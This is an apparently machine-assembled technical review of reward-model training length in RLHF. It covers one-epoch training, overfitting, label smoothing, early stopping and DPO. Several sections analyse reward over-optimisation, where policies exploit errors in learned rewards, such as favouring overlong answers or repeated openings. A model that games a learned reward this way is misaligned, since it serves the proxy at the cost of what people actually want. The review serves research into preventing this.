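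### Where the one-epoch custom comes from

The custom of training reward models for one epoch goes back largely to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties. They trained for one epoch in batches of 64 prompts, or about 520 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at $9\times10^{-6}$ and fell to a tenth of that. Changing it by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly and clearly worsened the validation loss.

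This finding concerns log loss for one kind of model on one dataset, but it has since become general advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends "1 epoch only" for datasets of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, on the grounds that reward models overfit extremely fast. Cohere's experience with a second epoch also supports this advice.

### What happened when teams trained for longer

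Zhu and colleagues reproduced the problem in 2024 with reward models that are small by today's standards, at 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They took pairs of answers from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and replaced the human labels with ones simulated from a 6-billion-parameter reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula. They trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 128, and the models began to overfit after one to two epochs. Because the simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a mismatch between that model and real human choices can't explain the result.

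Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, here moved each label 70% of the way towards the model's current prediction after every epoch. Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance after the first epoch. The label then falls from 1 to 0.72, and a second epoch with the same prediction brings it to about 0.64. With smoothing, test loss kept falling until the fit converged.

The declining weight on the recorded choice suggests why. It is 100% in the first epoch, 30% in the second and 9% in the third, and the total never exceeds 1.43 epochs' worth, however long training lasts. After the first few epochs, the model trains almost entirely on its own earlier predictions, which changes it little. Smoothing at this strength is therefore close to stopping after one or two epochs, but it works by changing the labels rather than by ending training.

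Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to restore the checkpoint with the best validation loss at the end of each epoch. This is early stopping in the ordinary sense, so the improvement can't all be credited to the smoothed labels. They also tried a second version of the method, which keeps the recorded labels but gives less weight to comparisons where the model is unsure. In theory this version has a better endpoint than the original, since the true rewards are one of its equilibria, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and still overfit.

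Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found much less damage. They trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three datasets:

- 18,000 comparisons of answers to general questions, labelled by people
- 40,000 synthetic comparisons of conversations
- 100,000 pairs of technical answers, ranked by upvotes

The team used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the same as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. They trained models for five epochs to study how the models learned individual comparisons, and held-out accuracy still hadn't fallen significantly. They used these models only for that study. For their working checkpoints, they stopped training when held-out accuracy no longer rose, after one or two epochs.

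The analysis of individual comparisons helps to explain the result. For each training comparison, Singhal and colleagues averaged the difference between the two rewards over the second to fifth epochs. Most of the averages were close to zero, so even after several passes the models had barely fitted most of the data. Because they had not memorised these comparisons, they showed little overfitting.

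In most of the comparisons that the models fit confidently, people had preferred the longer answer. Most of the models' confident mistakes came from favouring the longer answer when people had preferred the shorter one. Early stopping does little to prevent a shortcut like this if the model learns it first.

### Two epochs in RewardBench 2

The largest set of experiments comes from Malik and colleagues, who trained 120 reward models while building the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They trained each model on about 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, a curated set of about 80,000, or both. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score about 25%.

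The team lists the top-scoring model for each of eighteen combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of these models had trained for two epochs. This shows that two epochs are competitive, but not that they are generally better. Three epochs brought no strong benefit in the first experiments, and the team dropped that option.

The first experiments also varied the learning rate. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger dataset. The third column is the learning rate times the number of epochs, in units of $10^{-6}$.

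| Learning rate | Epochs | Learning rate × epochs | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 1 | 1 | 57.2 |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 2 | 2 | 60.1 |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 3 | 3 | 60.0 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1 | 3 | 60.0 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 2 | 6 | 63.5 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 3 | 9 | 61.9 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 1 | 20 | 55.6 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2 | 40 | 52.9 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 3 | 60 | 49.8 |

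A second epoch raises the score by about three points at the two lower learning rates and lowers it by almost three at the highest. The score rises with the product of learning rate and epochs until the product reaches 6, then falls, and the two runs with a product of 3 have the same score. In gradient flow, the step size times the number of steps is the training time $t$, so the nine runs look much like nine stopping times along a single path. By this measure, one epoch at the highest rate is more than twice as much training as three epochs at the middle rate.

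Nine runs are too few to establish this as a rule. Two models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so differences of about a point mean little. A high learning rate may also do harm by itself, for instance by overwriting useful features of the pretrained model. But at the highest rate, the score fell with each additional epoch, which the learning rate alone doesn't explain.

Other combinations were less sensitive to the number of epochs. At the middle learning rate, the same model trained on the smaller dataset scored 65.6, 66.7 and 66.1 after one, two and three epochs. A model from the Qwen family trained on the larger dataset scored 63.4, 63.7 and 62.2. Although its average barely changed with the second epoch, its score on questions with several equally good answers rose from 47.5 to 62.4. That part of the benchmark also tests whether the model's scores differ more between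 right and wrong answers than among right answers.

Extra epochs did not necessarily harm later use either. At the highest learning rate, going from one epoch to three lowered the average score from picking the best of 16 answers from 51.5 to 48.0, but policies trained against the same two reward models scored almost the same, at 60.7 and 60.2. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training, so a decline later in the run would not appear in these scores.

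### Why log loss and accuracy can disagree

Ouyang and colleagues found the damage in log loss, while Singhal and colleagues and Malik and colleagues measured how often the model ranked answers correctly. Both results can hold for the same model, because widening the gaps between its rewards makes it overconfident without changing how it ranks answers.

If a reward model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly and the two rewards in each pair always differ by the same amount, its log loss is no better than guessing once that difference reaches 1.8. A second epoch that only scaled up the rewards could therefore raise validation loss without changing accuracy.

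The InstructGPT team faced a similar conflict elsewhere in the project, when they trained language models on written demonstrations. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but they trained for 16 because further training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the answers. They chose the final models by reward-model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did.

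Besides making a reward model overconfident, extra training can make it rank responses less accurately, though this seems to depend on the data. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, test accuracy fell and log loss got worse. On a second dataset, of summaries, accuracy did not drop significantly.

RewardBench 2 also doesn't measure overfitting directly, because its comparisons come from a different source than the training data. Malik and colleagues tested their models on new prompts, mostly with answers they had checked for correctness. A model could get worse at predicting its original labellers' choices while getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The benchmark may therefore be the better guide for a team that cares about correct answers, but it is of very little use to a team trying to capture one person's taste.

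### Adapters, label noise and dataset size

Low-rank adapters may account for some of the tolerance that Singhal and colleagues found. They seem to have trained their reward models with adapters, since they merged adapters into the models before policy training. A rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable parameters, which is a small fraction of the number in the full matrix but more than the number of comparisons in their largest dataset. Adapters therefore don't rule out memorisation, although they may slow it at a low learning rate.

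Noisy labels should make extra epochs more harmful, because there are more mistakes to memorise, but there is little evidence on whether this happens in reward models. Singhal and colleagues' models reached 80% accuracy on the synthetic comparisons but only 61.5% on the human ones, which suggests that the human labels were noisier or harder to predict. Five epochs caused no significant drop in accuracy on either. GPT-4o's judgements are probably more consistent than those of a group of people, which may have helped the two-epoch models in RewardBench 2. Nobody has tested this by adding noise to those labels and varying the number of epochs.

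Cohere trained for only one epoch, even on the four million samples of its first stage. *Command A* gives a peak learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$ for that stage, twice the highest rate in the table above. The second stage peaked at only $3\times10^{-6}$. Cohere also used soft labels, which give a probability instead of a definite winner, so soft labels alone were apparently not enough to make repeated passes safe.

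### One epoch is a stopping rule

Training for one epoch is a stopping rule, and how strongly it regularises depends on the dataset size, batch size and learning rate. InstructGPT's single epoch had about 520 updates. Cohere's first stage, also one epoch, had up to about 3,900, at a peak learning rate more than four times as high. Measured by the number of updates times the peak learning rate, Cohere's epoch was up to about 30 times as much training as InstructGPT's.

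*RENEW* (2026) shows how much the number of updates can matter even when the number of labels is fixed. The method uses comparisons to improve a world model, which predicts how an environment responds to actions. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the model received 156 updates when the researchers drew two candidate predictions from each starting point. When they drew eight, each update used seven times as many labels, so the model received only 22. Drawing more candidates extracts more information from each query, but training ended too soon, and the loss of updates outweighed this benefit.

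With 300 comparisons and batches of 64, one epoch is five updates. Matching InstructGPT's 520 updates would take about 110 epochs, but that may be the wrong goal. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, the least-squares theory supports keeping the number of epochs constant as the dataset shrinks. Keeping the number of updates constant would mean training for 100 times as many epochs on 1,000 comparisons as on 100,000.

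The advantage of a single epoch is that every batch is new to the model, so its loss on a batch, measured before the update, estimates its loss on new data. The team can then watch for problems without holding out any comparisons, provided that no answer appears in more than one batch. From the second epoch on, the training loss no longer provides this estimate.

### Reward models with tens to a few thousand comparisons

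Most of the evidence so far comes from datasets of tens of thousands of comparisons or more. Researchers with smaller datasets usually train for more than one epoch, but they also tend to use other kinds of regularisation.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of fitting reward models to individual users. They trained rank-16 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, 30 times the rate Singhal and colleagues used. With 100,000 comparisons they trained for one epoch. With 10,000 they searched over 1, 3 and 10 epochs, and with 1,000 over 1, 10 and 100. The longest option keeps the number of updates constant across dataset sizes and the shortest keeps the number of epochs constant, so the search covers both rules. But the search was meant to tune each method fairly, and the study draws conclusions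 about personalisation methods, not training length.

Dong and colleagues also adapted models to new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. Further fine-tuning gave accuracies of 71% to 73%, compared with 74% for the unadapted model. Overfitting could explain the drop, in which case a shorter run might have helped. Alternatively, the new users' tastes may have been so close to the average that even 300 comparisons contained little worth learning. Testing several lengths of fine-tuning on the same users would help to distinguish the two explanations.

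*One Adapts to Any* holds that training separate parameters for each user on so little feedback inevitably leads to overfitting. Its method adapts to each user by taking only a few gradient steps on a small set of weights, which determine how much each of several shared reward functions counts for that user. The starting weights are learned from earlier users. In training, the method adapts the weights to one part of a user's comparisons, measures the loss on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights and the shared functions to reduce that loss.

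The number of steps is therefore fixed in advance, and the rest of the model is trained to work well with that number. This resembles combining early stopping with a prior centred on earlier users. The method performs well, but we can't tell from this how much the stopping contributes, because a model with the same starting point and few weights might do just as well if trained to convergence.

Another approach is to adapt so few parameters that long training does little harm. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a set of features from 60 raters and adapts only the weights on those features to each new user. In one experiment, 500 new users supplied 30 examples each. Adaptation took 6,000 updates with batches of 32 shared among all users, or about 13 passes over their 15,000 examples. The researchers compared this with adapting the whole last layer of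 an ordinary reward model under the same protocol, and they present the result as support for adapting only a few parameters. Both models trained for equally long, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of stopping earlier.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also represents each new user by a short list of weights, fitted by logistic regression with an explicit penalty. With so few weights, the fit is easy to run to convergence, and the penalty keeps the estimates finite even if the user's answers are separable. The method chooses which pair to ask about next based on how uncertain the model's prediction is.

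In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers supplied 400 comparisons to help train a robot to open a window. They answered 20 queries after every 10,000 steps of policy training, for the first 200,000 steps. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often with the paper's method, which starts from a heuristic reward, than with PEBBLE, an established method that does not. The advantage came from prior knowledge about the task, and the comparison did not vary how long the reward model trained.

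*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains for 20 epochs, rather than the customary one, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. It compares four training objectives, with and without a penalty on the rewards and with and without the reasons people gave for their choices. All four used the same offline training procedure, so the experiment tests the effects of the penalty and the reasons, but not whether 5 epochs would have been better than 20.

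*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* explains why demonstrations need fewer epochs than preferences. Demonstrations are long, and each one produces more comparisons than a single stated preference, so a reward model can learn to separate them from the agent's own behaviour very quickly. Preferences between short fragments of behaviour are harder to fit, so the researchers expect less of a problem with overfitting. This is the opposite of what the InstructGPT finding would suggest, and it fits the idea that slow learning, rather than a small number of passes, protects a model from overfitting.

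Zhu and colleagues varied training length with very little data, but only in a simulation. They used 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 possible answers, each with its own reward parameter. With ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.01, the loss over all pairs eventually rose with further epochs, whereas with smoothing it fell until convergence. They designed the problem to be difficult for maximum likelihood and ran it with one random seed. A reward model that shares features between answers could behave quite differently.

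None of these studies varies only the number of passes over a small set of human comparisons, so they can't separate the effect of early stopping from that of a good starting point, a penalty or a small number of weights.

The missing experiment would require little compute. Researchers could draw many sets of 300 comparisons from a large preference dataset and train a reward model on each for 100 epochs, starting from the same pretrained weights. Each run would process 30,000 comparisons, fewer than a single epoch in most of the larger studies. After every epoch, they could measure log loss and accuracy on 5,000 other comparisons, where an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points. Repeating the runs at several learning rates, with and without a penalty centred on the pretrained weights, would show whether early stopping still helps once the fit has a reasonable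 prior.

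## Whether stopping the reward fit prevents over-optimisation by the policy

A reward model can predict new comparisons well and still be a bad target for training a policy, because training pushes the policy towards whichever answers score highest. Early stopping therefore prevents over-optimisation only if it removes the errors the policy would otherwise exploit.

### Three sources of error in a learned reward

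Some of a reward model's errors are noise from having few comparisons. Others concern answers that the comparisons never cover, or preferences that the model has no way to represent. Least squares shows how differently stopping affects them. Subtracting the true coefficient $b^*$ from the earlier formula for a fit that starts at $b_0$ gives its error at time $t$ in a direction with variance $s$:

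$$b(t)-b^* = \left(1-e^{-ts}\right)(\hat b-b^*) + e^{-ts}\,(b_0-b^*)$$

The term with $\hat b-b^*$ is noise, and stopping early shrinks it. The other term is the error in the pretrained starting value, which training removes when $s$ is large. If the comparisons don't vary along this direction, $s$ is zero and the error stays at $b_0-b^*$ no matter when training stops.

The formula does not account for preferences that no setting of the coefficients can express. Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and dislike anything beyond that, but the reward can only be a linear function of length. If nearly all the training answers are shorter than 300 words, the model learns that longer is better and gets almost every comparison right. Stopping early makes the slope smaller, but a policy trained on this reward still moves towards 1,000-word answers.

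The earlier example of three answers, where answer 3 won its only comparison by luck, shows both what stopping can do for a policy and where it fails. A policy trained to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ ends at

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.2$ and a starting policy that gives each of three answers equally often, the rewards from $t=10$ produce a policy that gives the best answer, answer 1, 91% of the time. The rewards from $t=14{,}600$ produce a policy that almost never gives it. Stopping the fit early solves the problem in this example, where noise is the only problem.

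We now add a fourth answer. Its true reward is 0, but the pretrained network starts it at 1 because it is long. No comparison involves it, so its reward never changes. Answer 1 never scores above 0.5, so at every stopping time the top score is answer 4's or, later, answer 3's. A policy trained on the rewards from $t=10$ now gives answer 4 about 92% of the time.

The formula for the policy depends only on $\hat r/\beta$, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Stopping early usually leaves reward differences smaller, so part of any benefit to the policy may come from an effectively stronger KL penalty, which a developer could have obtained directly by raising $\beta$.

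### Why optimisation finds the errors that remain

Suppose that, across the starting policy's answers, true reward and each kind of error are independent and normally distributed. If the policy may diverge from its start by a KL of $K$, the best use of the learned reward raises each component by

$$\sqrt{2K}\;\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sqrt{V}}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that component and $V$ is the total variance of the learned reward. Let true reward have variance 1, noise 0.5, and the errors that stopping can't reach 0.5. At $K=8$, true reward rises by 2.83 and each kind of error adds 1.41 to the score. If stopping early cut the variance of the noise to 0.1 at no cost to the signal, true reward would rise by 3.16 instead. But the contribution of the remaining errors would also grow, from 1.41 to 1.58, because the policy would spend less of its divergence on noise.

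True reward never falls in this simple model, but it would fall if a rare kind of answer were bad and had a very high learned reward. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers has a true reward of −2 and a learned reward of 6. For all other answers, the learned reward equals the true reward and follows a standard normal distribution. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

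| Answers drawn ($N$) | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 5.21 | 0.15 |

A held-out set of 1,000 comparisons would have only an 18% chance of including any of the bad answers. Held-out loss would stay low throughout, so no stopping rule based on it would be triggered by them.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard measure of how well a dataset covers a policy. For a single prompt, it is the sum of $\pi(a)^2/\pi_{\text{data}}(a)$ over all answers $a$, where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the compared answers came from. In one of the paper's examples, the best of three answers makes up 93% of the data and the rarest 3%. The measure is 1.08 for a policy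 that always gives the best answer and 33 for one that always gives the rarest. Methods that lower the scores of uncertain answers need good coverage only of the policy they are compared against. The guarantees for methods that use the fitted reward without such a correction, including DPO, require good coverage of every policy, because training could end at any of them.

A better fit would be enough to prevent over-optimisation, on average, if the learned reward of every answer were its posterior mean under a correct prior. Any policy chosen from the same data would then earn, on average, exactly the true reward that the model predicts, a fact that Aouad and colleagues use in a proof. This holds even for answers that nobody has compared. But the prior has to be right about those answers, and we can't check that from the comparisons. In the four-answer example, the starting reward of 1 acted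 as a prior belief about answer 4, and it was wrong.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold reward model

Most experiments on over-optimisation use a "gold" reward model in place of people to label the comparisons. A smaller reward model learns from those labels, a policy trains against the smaller model, and the gold model scores the policy's answers at each stage.

When Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Their labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so over-optimisation doesn't require labelling mistakes. They also varied the number of comparisons, but described its effect as less regular than that of reward model size and gave no formula for it.

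Aouad and colleagues set out to supply one. In their theory, each answer's true reward is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

This bound holds however the comparisons are used, whatever the stopping rule or prior. With 300 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the logarithm is 1.95, and diverging further than that cannot raise the bound. Best-of-$N$ reaches this divergence at about $N=18$. With 3,000 comparisons the limit rises to 4.1, or about $N=164$, and the largest possible gain rises from 2.0 to 2.9 standard deviations. The theory is pessimistic in assuming that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, because real reward models share features between answers. The value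 of $p$ for a real dataset is unknown.

A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them for one pass. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, the peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth proportional to $M$ explained only 57%.

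The results for small datasets need some care because some of the apparent benefit of more data could come from more training. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the reward model with the smallest dataset received one update and the one with the largest received 500. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-$N$ and by reweighting existing answers, and left policy training to future work.

### Policies trained against the best checkpoint

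Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing this question directly. For each reward model, they used the usual standard of lowest validation loss to choose a checkpoint, which is in effect early stopping. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against that checkpoint with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy still over-optimised within a few thousand steps.

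The same experiment gives evidence that the fit does matter. Zhu and colleagues also trained reward models on the same comparisons with iterative data smoothing, their method of softening the labels after each epoch. With these models, the gold score kept rising throughout the policy's training. At least some of the harmful error in the early-stopped models therefore came from how they were fitted.

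On a second dataset, which contained summaries, the two kinds of reward model differed only slightly in held-out loss and accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed significantly in gold score. This counts against Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models with equal held-out loss are about equally robust.

This experiment cannot show how much early stopping helped, because it includes no policy trained against a later, overfitted checkpoint. Such a policy might have failed sooner. The KL penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and smoothing may have helped partly by making the rewards smaller. All the models were small and learned from simulated labels, whereas real labellers are less consistent and disagree in ways that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. Zhu and colleagues attribute both overfitting and over-optimisation to noise in the preference data,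 but concede that bias may contribute too.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did vary how long the reward model trained. Their reward models were judges that read two stories and write which is better, instead of scoring each one. Some of the judges write out their reasoning first. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes.

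In one experiment, researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps and trained a policy against each version. The judge's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300, yet training against the step-250 judge produced a better policy than training against the step-300 judge. Stopping early helped here, but held-out accuracy would not have signalled when to stop, because it was still improving. This is a single comparison in creative writing, and the judge was trained by reinforcement learning instead of by minimising log loss.

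Other results from the study are consistent with this. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict, at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges led to policies with higher peak gold ratings. Those policies also lost less after their peak, an average of 60 rating points compared with 130 for policies from the reasoning judges.

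The gold ratings may be unreliable. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family as the other judges, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When a different and larger judge compared the best outputs of the two kinds of policy, those from policies trained by verdict-only judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories began with the same line.

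### Direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so stopping early ends both the reward fit and the policy's training. This should make early stopping more effective, but two recent studies seem to disagree about whether it works.

Barla and colleagues trained low-rank adapters on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, using the UltraFeedback dataset. After every epoch, each model answered the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared its answers with the initial model's. For every model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with higher win rates. Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping cannot solve the problem.

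All these runs used the same random seed, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain. Barla and colleagues also propose a rival method, which cautiously combines several DPO policies, so they have an interest in early stopping falling short. Even so, the gap between loss and win rate is plausible, because overconfidence can raise DPO's loss, as it does an ordinary reward model's, while the policy's answers are still improving.

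*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes early stopping as important for preference tuning. The team trained with DPO for one epoch and tuned the dataset size, so a smaller dataset meant an earlier stop. Performance improved up to a point that depended on the task, then declined with further training. Each run used every pair only once, so repeated passes can't explain the decline. A likelier cause is that the policy moved too far from its starting point.

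The two studies agree that DPO can run for too long, but they use different signals to decide when to stop. Barla and colleagues reject stopping by held-out loss, whereas *Olmo 3* chose checkpoints by their scores on a suite of benchmarks, followed by informal tests of the answers. Benchmarks measure the quality of the policy's own answers, while held-out loss measures how well the policy ranks answers that other models wrote.

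Barla and colleagues' own figures suggest that the quality of a policy's answers can be monitored during training, although they reply that nobody can do this. Generating and judging the benchmark answers for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on one processor, while an epoch of ordinary training took 3.6 hours. When they compare their method with two other remedies, they also report each one at its best epoch, which amounts to early stopping by win rate.

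Checking the answers takes compute, though. The *Olmo 3* team spent between 10% and 20% of its compute on evaluation while developing its 7-billion-parameter model. Scores from repeated runs on the chat benchmark typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which could hide the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints. A language model that judges answers can also be biased, and using its judgements to choose among many checkpoints slightly favours those that exploit its biases. A team trying to capture one person's taste has no ready-made benchmark to use.

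### Stopping or restraining the policy instead

When the reward model is separate from the policy, developers can limit the policy without changing the reward model's fit. A KL penalty is the easiest limit to apply, because it needs only the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to the same answers, with no judgement of their quality. For the same reason, the penalty can't distinguish a change that improves the answers from one that exploits the reward model.

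A strong penalty can therefore prevent improvement as well as exploitation. Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty's strength in DPO, applied to fresh answers from the policy, and found that none of the settings they tried was too weak. As they lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, and the estimated KL divergence at the peak rose from about 0.06 to 0.89.

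The policy may need even less restraint when a program can check its answers. *Olmo 3* removed the KL penalty from its reinforcement learning stage and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation. Most of the rewards came from checking mathematical answers, running code or verifying that an answer followed precise instructions, so fewer of them depended on a learned reward model that could be wrong.

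Even so, the right stopping point depended on which skills the team wanted. Extending the largest model's training from 750 to 2,300 steps raised its score on one instruction-following test from 47.6 to 68.1 but lowered its score on the chat benchmark from 74.2 to 69.1. In another experiment, training only on precise instructions improved the ability to follow them but reduced chat quality, and mixing in other kinds of tasks prevented that loss.

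A stopping step found for one policy may not suit another. Raychev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The larger policies may have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, though the study doesn't establish this.

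Win rates can also be used to decide when to stop training the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares each new checkpoint with the previous policy on a fixed set of prompts, keeps the one that wins most often, and stops if even that checkpoint's win rate is below a threshold. However, the winners are chosen using the current reward model. Because the learned reward keeps rising during over-optimisation, an over-optimised policy would pass this test easily. The rule can detect stalled training, but detecting exploitation requires a judge that the policy hasn't been trained against.

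The same method updates the reward model as the policy changes. After each round of policy training, Shi and colleagues pair an answer from the new policy with one from the old policy and train the reward model to prefer the new one. They discard pairs in which the old reward model strongly favours the old answer. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Three rounds of DPO without updating the reward model reached 47.2%.

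The improvement measured by an outside judge is encouraging, but the new pairs add no information about what people want. Their labels are based on the assumption that the latest policy is better. If that policy has started to exploit the reward model, the filter will keep the pair because the old reward model already scores the exploit highly, and the update will then train the reward model to reward the exploit.

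Human judgements of the policy's current answers avoid this circularity, but they are expensive for a small project. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 400 judgements, more than the 300 comparisons the team used to train its reward model. The judgements can also serve as training data. The InstructGPT team collected comparisons of answers from its best current policy and used them to train new reward models. In the four-answer example, a few comparisons between answers 1 and 4 would give the fit its first evidence about answer 4, which no choice of stopping time could provide.
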